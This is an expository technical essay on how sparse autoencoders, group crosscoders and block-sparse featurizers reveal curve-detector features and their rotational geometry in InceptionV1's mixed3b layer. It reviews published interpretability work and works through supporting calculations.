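Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the ten channels as rotated copies of one feature. As a curve in the image rotates, one channel's activation falls and another's rises. Ten evenly spaced copies would be 36° apart. Real families are less regular, and Olah and colleagues mention that some have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing.

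*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) lists 30 curve-related channels in mixed3b, including detectors for circles, spirals, S-shapes and pairs of curves. The layer has 480 channels, and all 30 are among the 96 in its 5×5 branch. Voss, Goh and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. An SAE trained on that branch alone therefore receives all the channels anyone had linked to curves.

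Photographs are a poor way to establish what such a channel detects. Many of the images that most strongly activate channel 379, one of the ten, show clocks, so a researcher might mistake it for a clock detector. Without seeing the channel's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at a very different orientation. The strongest activations came from clear curves. But the channel is active at about 11% of positions, usually weakly, and clear curves are rare in photographs. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the channel's average activation. Some of the remainder came from labelling errors, because many images that Cammarata had labelled unrelated contained faint curves.

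### How the drawings work

Researchers know exactly what is in an image they have drawn. The approach comes from neuroscience. Oleskiw (2014) describes a set of 51 shapes for testing cells in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. Each shape has four to eight contour segments, each with one of five curvatures, and the experimenters rotated the shapes in steps of 45°. Those steps would be too coarse for mixed3b, where a gap between two curve channels could fall between two test orientations.

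The Circuits researchers wrote a program that draws a single curve with a given orientation and radius. A drawing the size of a receptive field produces one activation per channel. Repeating this for many combinations of orientation and radius produces a heatmap for each channel, with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other.

For the curve channels, the bright region of the heatmap is roughly a triangle, because each channel responds to a narrow range of orientations when the curve is nearly straight and to a wider range when it is tightly bent. An arc of length $L$ and radius $r$ turns through an angle of $L/r$ radians, so an arc 60 pixels long turns through 29° if its radius is 120 pixels, but through 115° if its radius is 30 pixels. The tighter arc contains pieces of many gentler curves, each at a different orientation, so it partly matches several detectors at once. The range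 of orientations grows from none in a straight line to all of them in a full circle.

The triangles also have ragged edges. The channels detect curves, but not very robustly, since changes in orientation or radius that a person can barely see sometimes move the activation by several standard deviations.

Further drawings tested other explanations. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference. Sharp angles were a harder test, since a channel might respond to any line at the right orientation, curved or not. The channels did respond to angles, mainly when one side lined up with part of the curve that the channel detects. The response was strongest where the whole angle most resembled that curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the strongest response rose at every stage. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later used drawn curves in *Curve Circuits*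 to compare these channels with curve detectors they had built by hand.

### Responses in standard deviations

Raw activations have no natural scale, so the Circuits researchers measured each response against the channel's behaviour on photographs:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $a$ is the activation on the drawing, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's activations over the dataset. Some drawings reached $z = 24$. A few black lines can thus excite a curve channel far more than almost anything in a photograph.

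A value of 24 would be practically impossible under a normal distribution, but activations have a much longer tail. The Circuits researchers found that the positive activations of channel 379 roughly follow an exponential distribution. Suppose a unit is active at a fraction $p$ of positions, and its active values are exponential with mean $m$. Then

$$\mu = pm, \qquad \sigma = m\sqrt{p(2-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.11$, $\sigma$ is $0.46m$, and a response 24 standard deviations above the mean occurs at about two positions in a million, so a large dataset would contain some examples.

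The formula also shows why response height is a poor basis for comparing channels with SAE features. If two units each respond to a drawing with ten times their mean active value, a unit active at 11% of positions has a $z$ of about 22, and a unit active at 1% has a $z$ of about 71. The second $z$ is higher because the unit's rare activity makes its $\sigma$ small. SAE training favours rarely active features, so their tall peaks are partly a result of sparsity. The orientation at which a unit peaks, and how quickly its response falls off on either side, do not depend on this scaling.

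### Radial tuning curves and the gaps

Ten heatmaps are awkward to compare, so Cammarata proposed a more compact plot, the radial tuning curve. The direction from the centre represents the orientation of the drawn curve, and the distance from the centre represents the response. A channel that responds to one range of orientations appears as a single petal, and a complete family appears as a ring of petals.

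InceptionV1 has curve detectors in several consecutive layers, and the plots show differences between them. The detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a have a second, smaller petal on the opposite side because they also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180°, while the ten in mixed3b have only one petal each.

The ring for mixed3b has two large gaps near the top of the plot and smaller ones near the bottom. As a partial explanation, the Circuits researchers pointed out that mixed3b also has "double curve" channels, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. Some of these responses fall in the gaps.

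The network may still respond to curves at orientations that fall in a gap. Each channel's tuning is roughly bell-shaped, similar to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 18°, and falls to about zero when a curve is 45° from the channel's best orientation. With channels 36° apart, a curve halfway between two of them would activate each at 61% of its peak. If two neighbours were 70° apart, a curve in the middle would still activate both at 15% of their peaks. For channels that peak at 24 standard deviations, that is about 3.6 standard deviations, well above average. In principle, later layers could compute the orientation by combining the two weak responses.

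In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the missing detectors as having no associated channel. An SAE can be used to look for a direction in the branch that responds to the missing orientations as selectively as the ten channels respond to theirs.

### Gorton's test of SAE features

Gorton first had to make sure that the network was the one the Circuits researchers had studied. Lucent, a widely used PyTorch library for feature visualization, includes a converted copy of InceptionV1. Gorton compared it with the original and found small differences in a normalization layer that significantly changed the network's behaviour. Without a correction, a new curve feature might have come from the faulty copy rather than the original network.

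Gorton then measured the responses of SAE features to drawn curves over a range of orientations and radii, and plotted them in the same two ways as the Circuits researchers, again in standard deviations. Some features closely match known curve channels. This is a useful check, because an SAE that missed the clearest detectors in the layer would be hard to trust about new ones. Other features peak where the known channels leave gaps in the ring, filling several of them. Their plots have the same general form as those of the known channels.

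*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison with features from a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. It too finds that the channels cover orientation coarsely and that the SAE features fill most of the gaps. The result therefore does not seem to depend on one way of enforcing sparsity.

The tests with drawn curves are good evidence that the new features are selective for curves, and few claims about SAE features in vision models have such direct support. Each drawing contains only one curve, so the response cannot come from clocks, wheels or other things that tend to accompany curves in photographs. The curve's orientation is also known exactly, so whether a feature fills a gap can be measured instead of judged by eye.

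It is less clear what the features consist of. The simplest detector for a gap would add the two channels on either side of it, but this works only if the gap is narrow. The sum of two equal bell curves has a single peak in the middle only if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, or 36° with the tuning assumed above. With neighbours 70° apart, the sum is 1.0 at either channel's best orientation and 0.3 midway between them. To peak in the middle of a gap this wide, the encoder has to subtract channels from further round the ring or use other channels in the branch.

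If the feature relies on other channels, such as the double-curve ones, it recovers information that was hard to see in individual channels, which is what SAEs are for. If it relies only on the ten known channels, the SAE has sharpened an existing code for orientation but found nothing hidden. Both cases would produce the same petal in the plot, but the feature's encoder vector would help to tell them apart.

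### How many detectors were missing

Gorton does not say how many new detectors there are, and plots only some of them. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and believes its examples are representative, but does not defend that belief systematically. Later the same year, in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) recalled finding "many additional curve detectors", again without a number. Readers therefore cannot tell what fraction of the 768 features detect curves, or how many curve-like features Gorton looked at before choosing which to plot.

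A count of curve detectors would also need careful interpretation. The dictionary has room for many more than ten, and a larger dictionary might divide the same range of orientations more finely. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue that the separate features are slices of one continuous structure, in which case their number reflects the SAE and not the network. Coverage is a better measure, and a researcher could assess it by reporting the strongest response of any channel and of any SAE feature at every orientation, then checking how much of the range remains poorly covered.

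Comparing the SAE features with random combinations of the branch's channels would also help. If the random combinations filled the gaps nearly as well, we would learn little about the SAE from the gap-filling. A random combination seems unlikely to produce one clean petal with nothing elsewhere in the ring, but it would be easy to measure how often that happens.

### What a curve on a blank background leaves out

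Drawings vary only in ways the experimenter has thought of. In *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) tested the idea that the classic tuning curves of neuroscience are slices through a tuning landscape with many more dimensions. For a curve feature, orientation and radius define one such slice. A feature could have a perfect petal-shaped response in that slice and still respond to fur or lettering, which none of the drawings contain.

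Images optimized to activate InceptionV1's own curve channels show small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Tests with plain arcs would not have revealed this effect. The Circuits researchers considered several explanations, including the spokes of wheels and the markings on clocks, but did not settle on one.

Drawings can also make a channel look stranger than it is. In drawings, channel 406 in mixed4a appears to detect upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other orientations. In photographs, the channel responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Such a rim is a tilted circle and contains curves at several orientations, which explains the extra responses. Tests of the new SAE features should therefore supplement drawings with dataset examples from the full range of activation.

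Drawings also do not test whether the network uses a feature. A direction in the branch can track a curve's orientation precisely even if nothing in mixed4a depends on it. One could check by removing the feature from the activations and measuring the effect on later channels or the predicted classes, but Gorton's test does not include this step. The ten original channels have an advantage here because each is a separate output of the network with its own weights into the next layer, whereas an SAE feature is a direction that a researcher has chosen to measure.

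### The double-curve channel

Gorton also examined one double-curve channel, mixed3b/n/359, in detail. The Circuits researchers had already suspected it was polysemantic. Superposition is a natural explanation, because two curves at very different orientations rarely appear in the same place in an image.

Gorton found three main SAE features for this channel, those whose decoder directions have the largest entries for it. Two are ordinary curve detectors, one for each of the channel's orientations, which Gorton calls the left and right curves. The third is another double-curve detector, so the SAE separated the two orientations but also left a feature that combines them.

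Some of the missing detectors may have been inside double-curve channels, which respond at some of the orientations that the ten single-curve channels don't cover. Splitting such a channel into its two halves would produce single-curve features at those orientations. Gorton doesn't trace the gap-filling features back to particular channels, so this link remains a guess.

Gorton suspected that the leftover double feature was a failure of the SAE, and so trained two more SAEs with larger L1 coefficients and looked for the three corresponding features in each. As the coefficient increased, the maximum activation of the double feature fell, while those of the left and right features rose.

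The two single-curve features rose while the double feature declined, which suggests that they were coming to represent some of what the double feature had represented. Shrinkage alone could explain the decline, but it would have lowered the single-curve features too.

A small calculation shows why a stronger penalty would cause this. Suppose a left curve activates channel 359 at strength 1, together with a pattern of other channels that also has length 1. A right curve does the same, but with a different pattern at right angles to the first. The SAE has a left feature, a right feature and a double feature that consists of channel 359 alone. It can assign any share $\alpha$ of channel 359 to the left and right features and leave the rest to the double feature. A left curve then activates the left feature at $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ and the double feature at $1-\alpha$.

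| Share of channel 359 in the left and right features | Activation of the left feature | Activation of the double feature | Total L1 penalty, divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 1.41 |

All three rows reconstruct the curve perfectly, but the last has the lowest penalty. Down the table, the double feature shrinks and the single-curve features grow, as in Gorton's experiment. With a small penalty coefficient, training may not reach the last row. A separate feature for channel 359 can reduce the squared error if that channel's share of the response varies between curves, and when the coefficient is small, this reduction outweighs the added penalty.

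If the network represents only a left curve and a right curve, the last row is correct. In that case, the double feature is an artefact of too weak a penalty, and Gorton's larger coefficients removed it.

But the network might also represent "a curve at either of these orientations" as a single feature. InceptionV1 combines alternatives like this elsewhere. In conv2d1, for example, some channels respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark, because they add up detectors for both cases. If mixed3b does something similar with curves, the first row is correct, and the stronger penalty splits a real feature between its neighbours. The SAE would show the same trend as the coefficient increased, because the arithmetic is identical. The experiment supports the idea that the double feature can be absorbed into the other two, but it doesn't show that doing so is correct.

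The measurements cover only three SAEs, and separately trained dictionaries can differ even with identical settings, so deciding which features correspond takes some judgement. Maximum activation also depends on a single example, so a double feature whose maximum fell by half could still be active as often as before. Gorton could have checked this by comparing how often each feature was active, or its total activation over the dataset.

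Drawings could help decide between the two explanations. If the double feature is only a remainder, it should be active only when the left or right feature is active. If a shape activated it strongly without activating either single-curve feature, the double feature would be hard to explain as an artefact. Drawings with both curves would also help, because a detector for the pair should respond more to the two together than to either alone, while a detector for "either one" need not. The weights into mixed4a would give stronger evidence. If later channels treat the double feature differently from the left and right features, the network uses it for something the two single-curve features do not cover.

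## Rotated images and the geometry of the curve family

A curve can have any orientation, but a dictionary has a finite number of features. The curve features in mixed3b might each stand for something separate in the network, or they might divide up one continuous structure, as colour names divide up the spectrum.

Rotating the image is a natural way to study the geometry of the curve family. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues call a representation $f$ equivariant to a transformation $g$ if $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$, meaning that transforming the image has the same effect as rearranging the activations. Convolution guarantees this kind of regularity for sideways shifts, but nothing in InceptionV1's design guarantees it for rotation.

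### Thirty-two versions of one photograph

In *Group Crosscoders*, Gorton builds rotation into the training of the dictionary. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations at once, usually from different layers or different models. A group crosscoder uses activations from transformed copies of the same image. Gorton's procedure for mixed3b has five steps:

1. Rotate a photograph in 16 steps of 22.5°, and do the same with its mirror image, which gives 32 versions. Mathematicians call this set of transformations the dihedral group of order 32.
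2. Run every version through InceptionV1 and take the mixed3b feature maps.
3. Pick ten positions from the untransformed feature map, favouring large magnitudes. They must lie inside a circle, because rotation carries the corners out of the picture. Even the largest circle that fits excludes 21% of the grid.
4. Undo each transformation on its feature map, so that one grid coordinate refers to the same part of the photograph in all 32 maps.
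5. Join the 32 position vectors for that coordinate into one vector of 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers, and train the crosscoder to predict it.

The encoder receives only the 480 numbers from the untransformed image, $x_0$:

$$f(x_0) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x_0) + b_d .$$

The loss has the same form as in Gorton's ordinary SAEs, but a decoder direction now has 32 blocks of 480 numbers. For a feature that detects upward-facing curves, the first block describes the activations that such a curve causes, the second describes the activations when the curve is rotated by 22.5°, and so on. Feature visualization works as it does for an ordinary SAE, since the encoder needs only one image.

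The dictionary still needs separate features for separate orientations, but their decoder directions contain the same blocks in a different order. Take a simpler version with four rotations of 90°, and write U, R, D and L for the patterns that upward, rightward, downward and leftward curves produce. The upward feature has the blocks (U, R, D, L) and the rightward feature has (R, D, L, U). An ordinary cosine similarity compares U with R, R with D and so on, and finds little in common. After moving the second list round by one place, the two are identical. Gorton's measure tries every such rearrangement and keeps the best:

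$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G} \cos\big(d_i,\, g(d_j)\big).$$

A rotation cyclically shifts the blocks within each half of the vector. A reflection swaps the halves and reverses the order of the rotations. Two curve features whose orientations don't differ by a multiple of 22.5° cannot line up perfectly, but they are misaligned by at most 11.25°. With the bell-shaped tuning of the known channels, an 11.25° misalignment would still give a similarity of about 0.91.

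### Families and their symmetries

Gorton drew a two-dimensional map of the features with UMAP, an algorithm designed to place similar items close together. The features formed distinct clusters, which largely match the families the Circuits researchers had grouped by hand. One cluster, of divots and corners, runs from angular shapes to rounded ones. A map of features from an ordinary SAE on the whole layer also had structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were much less clear.

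This comparison changes both the model and the similarity measure. The map of the ordinary SAE uses plain cosine similarity, which gives no reason to put upward and downward curves together, whereas Gorton's measure treats exact rotated copies as identical. The clearer clusters may therefore come largely from the measure rather than the crosscoder. An appendix describes a method that could separate these effects. It records how strongly an ordinary SAE feature responds to each version of many images, then rearranges those responses in the same way. Gorton worked on this method first but omits its results, noting that the vectors become very long.

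The blocks within one feature also show its symmetry. For a curve feature, the rotated blocks match again only after 360°, while for a line feature they also match after 180°, because a half-turn leaves a line unchanged. These symmetries are already known, but the method needs no drawings or labels, so it can also measure the symmetry of a feature nobody has described. Reflections add further information. An arc is symmetric about its middle, so its mirror image is also a rotated copy of it. A half-turn leaves an S-shape unchanged, but no rotation turns it into its mirror image.

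The researcher has to choose the transformations, and 16 rotations suit mixed3b better than later layers. Olah and colleagues found that rotated copies of a feature become less prominent in the middle of the network, while horizontally flipped pairs, such as detectors for left- and right-facing dog snouts, become common.

A group crosscoder can show that curve features are rotated copies of each other. But it samples only 16 orientations and still assigns different orientations to different features, so it does not show whether the copies are parts of one structure.

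### Why an SAE cuts up a circle

Suppose a network represents orientation as a point on a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. The circle is a simple manifold, a curved structure where a few numbers (here one angle) specify a point. Four SAE features, one each for right, up, left and down, are enough to reconstruct it perfectly. For most orientations, two of the four are active.

More features would still lower the loss. With $n$ evenly spaced directions, the two nearest to a point can reconstruct it exactly, and their total activation averages $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$. If the SAE can use only one feature at a time, as in TopK with $k = 1$, extra features reduce the squared error instead.

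| Features on the circle | Average L1 penalty with exact reconstruction, divided by λ | Average squared error with one active feature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on this kind of circle. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAEs divided the circle more finely, and the total loss fell slightly each time. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features.

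They worried that a dictionary might use up its features on a few common manifolds and never learn the rarer things. They modelled this by letting the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each manifold fall as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of dictionary features assigned to it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of distinct things a dictionary of size $N$ learns grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct things.

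But the effect largely disappeared when the points also varied in intensity. On data with radii between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional features after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because, in two dimensions, a ReLU feature needs a threshold to respond to less than half the circle, and a threshold that works at one intensity fails at others. With a threshold of 0.7, a feature covers 46° on each side of its best orientation at radius 1 and 70° at radius 2, but never fires at radius 0.5. Curves in photographs also vary in contrast, which is a reason to doubt that an SAE would keep dividing them into narrower ranges of orientation indefinitely. TopK is less affected because doubling a sample doesn't change the ranking of its features, apart from the effect of the offsets.

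Michaud and colleagues trained an SAE with 7,680 features on mixed3b and found that a meaningful fraction had a decoder direction almost identical to that of another feature. Either fine slicing or plain duplication could produce this. If two features have the same direction, an activation can be split between them without changing the reconstruction or the L1 penalty, so the training objective does little to remove the copy. For the curve family, testing the features on drawn curves could distinguish the two cases, because slices would peak at slightly different orientations and duplicates at the same one.

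### Blocks of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* replaces the single direction as the unit of the dictionary. Fel and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where $S$ is the small set of manifolds present in the sample. They take this model from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. The assumption behind an ordinary SAE is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray from the origin. Fel and colleagues add that each manifold fits inside a flat subspace with few dimensions. A circle needs only one angle to describe it but takes up two dimensions, so it needs a block of at least two directions.

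A block-sparse featurizer therefore divides its dictionary into blocks of $b$ directions. In the version that Fel and colleagues applied to InceptionV1, the directions $D_g$ in a block are at right angles to each other and the encoder reuses them:

$$z_g = \gamma D_g x, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{g \in \text{top } k} D_g^{\top} z_g ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a single learned scale. The featurizer keeps the $k$ blocks whose codes $z_g$ have the largest norms and sets the others to zero. Suppose one block has the code (3, 4) and another has (0, 4.5). Ranking individual numbers would put 4.5 first, but the norms are 5 and 4.5, so the first block wins and keeps both its coordinates. The norm gives how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates give its position on the manifold. Selection has to use the norm because the axes within a block are arbitrary. Rotating them changes the coordinates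 but leaves the norm the same. The code also has no ReLU, since a two-dimensional block restricted to positive coordinates could reach only a quarter of a circle.

Fel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data built from 128 known structures in a 128-dimensional space. Half were single directions, and half were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each sample was the sum of points from four structures. For each structure, they found the block that best predicted its presence and measured the fraction of variance ($R^2$) in the structure's contribution that the block reconstructed. Three versions of the featurizer scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible when the true subspaces are known. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53.

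The test data follow block sparsity's assumed model exactly, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Fel and colleagues scored the SAE on only as many features as each structure has dimensions, which is two for a circle. If eight features each cover an eighth of the circle, the best two reconstruct only a quarter of it, even if all eight together reconstruct the whole circle. The SAE's score of 0.53 therefore measures how compactly it represents each structure, not how much information it keeps. In a post about the paper, Fel and colleagues write that SAEs fragment a manifold's geometry more than they lose it.

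Blocks also take fewer bits to identify. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes 164 bits, while specifying which 48 of 24,576 separate features are active takes 497. But a block code must also include every coordinate of each active block. On DINOv3, a vision transformer, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest total descriptions. Blocks that allowed 16 dimensions used only about three on average. Their evidence for convolutional networks is narrower and comes from the curve family.

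### One block for every orientation

In InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions stays active for drawn curves at every orientation. In a radial tuning plot, the block fills the whole ring, while each channel or SAE feature makes one petal. As the curve rotates through 360°, the block's contribution traces a closed loop.

To see how the loop encodes orientation, Fel and colleagues split it into harmonics, components that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

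$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{n \ge 1} \big(u_n \cos n\theta + v_n \sin n\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the curve's orientation, $\bar{m}$ is the average contribution, and $u_n$ and $v_n$ are fixed vectors that span a plane. In the plane of harmonic $n$, the point goes round $n$ times while the curve goes round once. The first three harmonics carry 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The table gives the angle of the point in each plane for a few rotations.

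| Rotation of the curve | First harmonic | Second harmonic | Third harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 90° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
| 120° | 120° | 240° | 0° |
| 180° | 180° | 0° | 180° |

The first harmonic alone identifies the orientation, because its angle is different for every rotation. The second repeats every 180° and the third every 120°, but adding them makes similar orientations easier to tell apart. After a rotation of 22.5°, the cosine similarity to the starting point is 0.92 for the first harmonic alone and 0.81 for all three together.

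They also allow narrow tuning. A detector that weights the three equally responds as $\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the distance from its best orientation. This response peaks at 3, falls to zero at 45° and never rises above 0.06 again, which gives a single petal about as wide as those of the known curve channels. Because the detector needs no threshold, the difficulty with varying intensity on a flat circle does not rule out narrow SAE features for real curves.

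Enough harmonics can describe any closed loop, even one made of noise, so Fel and colleagues ran a control. They kept the first harmonic of the response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each had about 0.04% of the variance, several hundred times less than in the real response, so the real harmonics are clearly not noise.

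The control does not rule out a more ordinary explanation, which is that any family of evenly spaced, bell-shaped detectors has higher harmonics whose sizes depend only on the width of the bell. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in radians, the share of harmonic $n$ is proportional to $e^{-n^2\sigma^2}$. The last two rows of the table are calculations for idealized detectors. The first of these uses the 18° width that fits the known channels, and the second uses ten detectors that are each fully on for 36° and off elsewhere.

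| Percentage of variance | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to drawn curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Contribution of the curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control with one harmonic and noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Bell-shaped detectors, 18° wide | 39.0 | 29.0 | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| Ten on/off detectors | 21.5 | 19.5 | 16.4 | 12.7 |

The bell-shaped detectors come close to the raw response, so the harmonics look like another description of the tuning that the Circuits researchers measured in 2020 rather than additional information hidden in the channels. The shares also fall smoothly, with no sharp break after the third. The block weights the first harmonic more heavily than the raw response does, which somewhat blurs the network's code for orientation.

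Fel and colleagues also use the second harmonic to explain why some families of curve detectors repeat after 180°, an observation they attribute to Olah and colleagues. But Olah and colleagues describe the curve detectors as ten copies around a full circle, and attribute the 180° repetition of other families, such as line detectors, to symmetry. The second harmonic better explains the curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a, which respond weakly to curves turned by 180° and so have a stronger second harmonic. Straight lines would be a useful test. If line detectors share the curve block's second harmonic, drawn lines should move the point around that harmonic's plane but barely move it in the planes of the first and third.

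### Is the number of curve features an artifact?

Fel and colleagues conclude that the division of curves into many features is an artifact of the SAE, not a property of the network. They argue that training penalizes an SAE for each active direction, so it reduces the penalty by giving each stretch of a curved manifold its own direction. The circle example supports this, as does the fact that the number of slices depends on dictionary size.

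However, the single block is not independent evidence that the network has a single structure. A 16-dimensional block can hold anything that fits into 16 dimensions, including a loop that a dictionary of separate directions would have to divide. The raw response is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary. Its first four harmonics carry 94% of the variance, compared with 70% for ten on/off detectors. Mixed3b's response therefore changes smoothly from one orientation to the next, and there is no natural number of pieces to count. In 2024, Gorton had already mentioned evidence that the curve features form a manifold.

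The SAE's curve features are selective for a narrow range of orientations, and this selectivity is not an artifact, although the number of features is. The network's own ten channels also divide orientation into slices, and the network computes with those slices. Olah and colleagues found that curve detectors in one layer excite those with the same orientation in the next layer and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. The network can still treat orientation as a continuous quantity if the slices overlap and the weights between them vary smoothly. The "missing" detectors are best understood as parts of the loop that no channel is centred on.

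### Grouping the features afterwards

If an SAE preserves a manifold in pieces, it may be possible to reassemble them without training a new kind of dictionary. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a May 2026 post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of this work on manifolds took place, describes an attempt to do this by grouping SAE features that tend to be active together and examining the space each group spans.

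The right grouping rule depends on how the SAE represents the manifold. In the accompanying paper, Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three cases. In compact capture, a small fixed set of features is active everywhere on the manifold and works like a coordinate system. In shattering, each feature covers its own region and few are active together. Dilution lies between these two, with many features that partly overlap. Five types of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B all showed dilution on average.

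Similar decoder directions are a poor guide in all three cases, since features for distant parts of a loop can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, to the pattern of active and inactive features:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if not. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active, and $J_{ij}$ is the direct link between two features after allowing for all the others. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that the two tend to be active together, and a negative one that they exclude each other. Both count as links, because slices of a shattered manifold exclude each other.

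On nine features from three known manifolds (colours, days of the week and temperature), the Ising links and a simpler measure of joint activity both separated the groups clearly, but decoder similarity did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered colours and temperature, and found a new manifold for degrees of measurement uncertainty. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because features that respond to several things distort the statistics. Goodfire also doubts that it is the most efficient approach and is developing dictionaries designed to find manifolds directly.

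These results are for a language model, and mixed3b would pose its own difficulties. Two curve features 90° apart should rarely be active at the same position, but the same is true of features for smooth sky and dog fur, so rare co-activation doesn't show that two features belong to a common manifold. Exclusion is also hard to detect for rare features. Among Gorton's 13 million position vectors, two unrelated features each active in 1% of samples would coincide about 1,300 times, so a count near zero would suggest exclusion. If each were active in only 0.03%, they would coincide about once by chance, and a count of zero would be very weak evidence of exclusion.

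For curves, researchers can skip the statistics because drawn stimuli already give each feature's orientation. They could rotate a drawn curve, add up the contributions of all the curve features in an ordinary SAE at each angle, and split the total into harmonics. If each harmonic's share were close to its share in the raw response, the SAE would have preserved the geometry, but stored it inconveniently across many features.

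## Inspecting individual features from early to late layers

Researchers could draw test images for curve detectors because they already knew what the detectors should respond to. For most dictionary features they have no guess in advance, so they look at images that activate the feature and describe what those images share. How much they learn depends on which images and features they look at.

### Choosing images and features

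Gorton sampled images from ten activation intervals because a feature's strongest examples can be very unrepresentative. Suppose a feature's active values follow an exponential distribution, as those of curve channel 379 roughly do, and their maximum is 14 times their mean. The upper five intervals then contain fewer than one in 1,000 of the positions where the feature is active. The lowest interval contains 75% of those positions and 41% of the feature's total activation.

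The few strongest images would show almost nothing about the feature's typical behaviour, while a small random sample of active positions would almost never include a strong activation. Showing images from ten intervals of activation strength covers both, but gives each interval equal space on the page, however many positions it contains. A feature that seems to respond to one thing in nine intervals could still respond to a mix of things at three quarters of its active positions, if those positions fall in the remaining interval.

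Sampling from active positions also can't reveal what a feature misses. Suppose a set of photographs contains 1,000 boundaries between objects, and a feature fires on all of them except the 200 along fur. Every sampled example would show a boundary, so the feature would look like a perfect boundary detector. Finding the 200 misses requires checking the feature's activation on all 1,000 boundaries.

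The choice of features matters just as much. If only 5% of a 768-feature dictionary were easy to interpret, a paper could still draw its examples from 38 good features. A random sample would be far more informative. If 24 of 30 randomly chosen features were interpretable, the share in the whole dictionary would probably be between 63% and 90%. Gorton, Bozoukov and Sharma each worked as sole author, chose their own examples, and set no fixed criterion for calling a feature interpretable. Their examples can show that interpretable features exist, but not how common they are.

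In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should also test their interpretations with controlled experiments. Sharma did so for a few features, but most of the evidence from InceptionV1 comes from inspection alone.

### A brightness gradient and a boundary

Gorton presents one feature from each of the first five layers, next to the channel most similar to it. The example from conv2d1 is feature 196 (conv2d1/f/196), which detects brightness gradients (gradual changes from dark to light). It looks consistent across its range of activation. Its most similar channel, conv2d1/n/44, looks quite polysemantic. The SAE divides this channel among features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, and edges regardless of which side is dark.

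The Circuits researchers had sorted the 1,056 channels of these five layers into families, but they could not categorise n/44. This is limited evidence against the channel, because they spent only a few minutes on many channels. They also looked at more than Gorton did, studying how each channel was built from the previous layer and how the next layer used it, in addition to example images and feature visualizations.

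The features sharing n/44 respond to different kinds of pattern, which is stronger evidence that the channel is polysemantic than its division among several features. The conv2d1 dictionary has 256 features for 64 channels, so even a channel with one clear meaning could have sizeable entries in several decoder directions. A researcher could easily test the responses with drawings, since a position in conv2d1 depends on a patch only 11 pixels wide. The drawings could show smooth ramps, sharp edges and colour changes at every angle, and the researcher could compare how f/196 and n/44 respond to them.

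Gorton's example from mixed3b shows a smaller improvement. Channel 376 responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE appears to split it into a generic boundary detector, f/95, and a detector for fur boundaries at the same orientation. The channel was already understandable, and the SAE made its meaning more precise.

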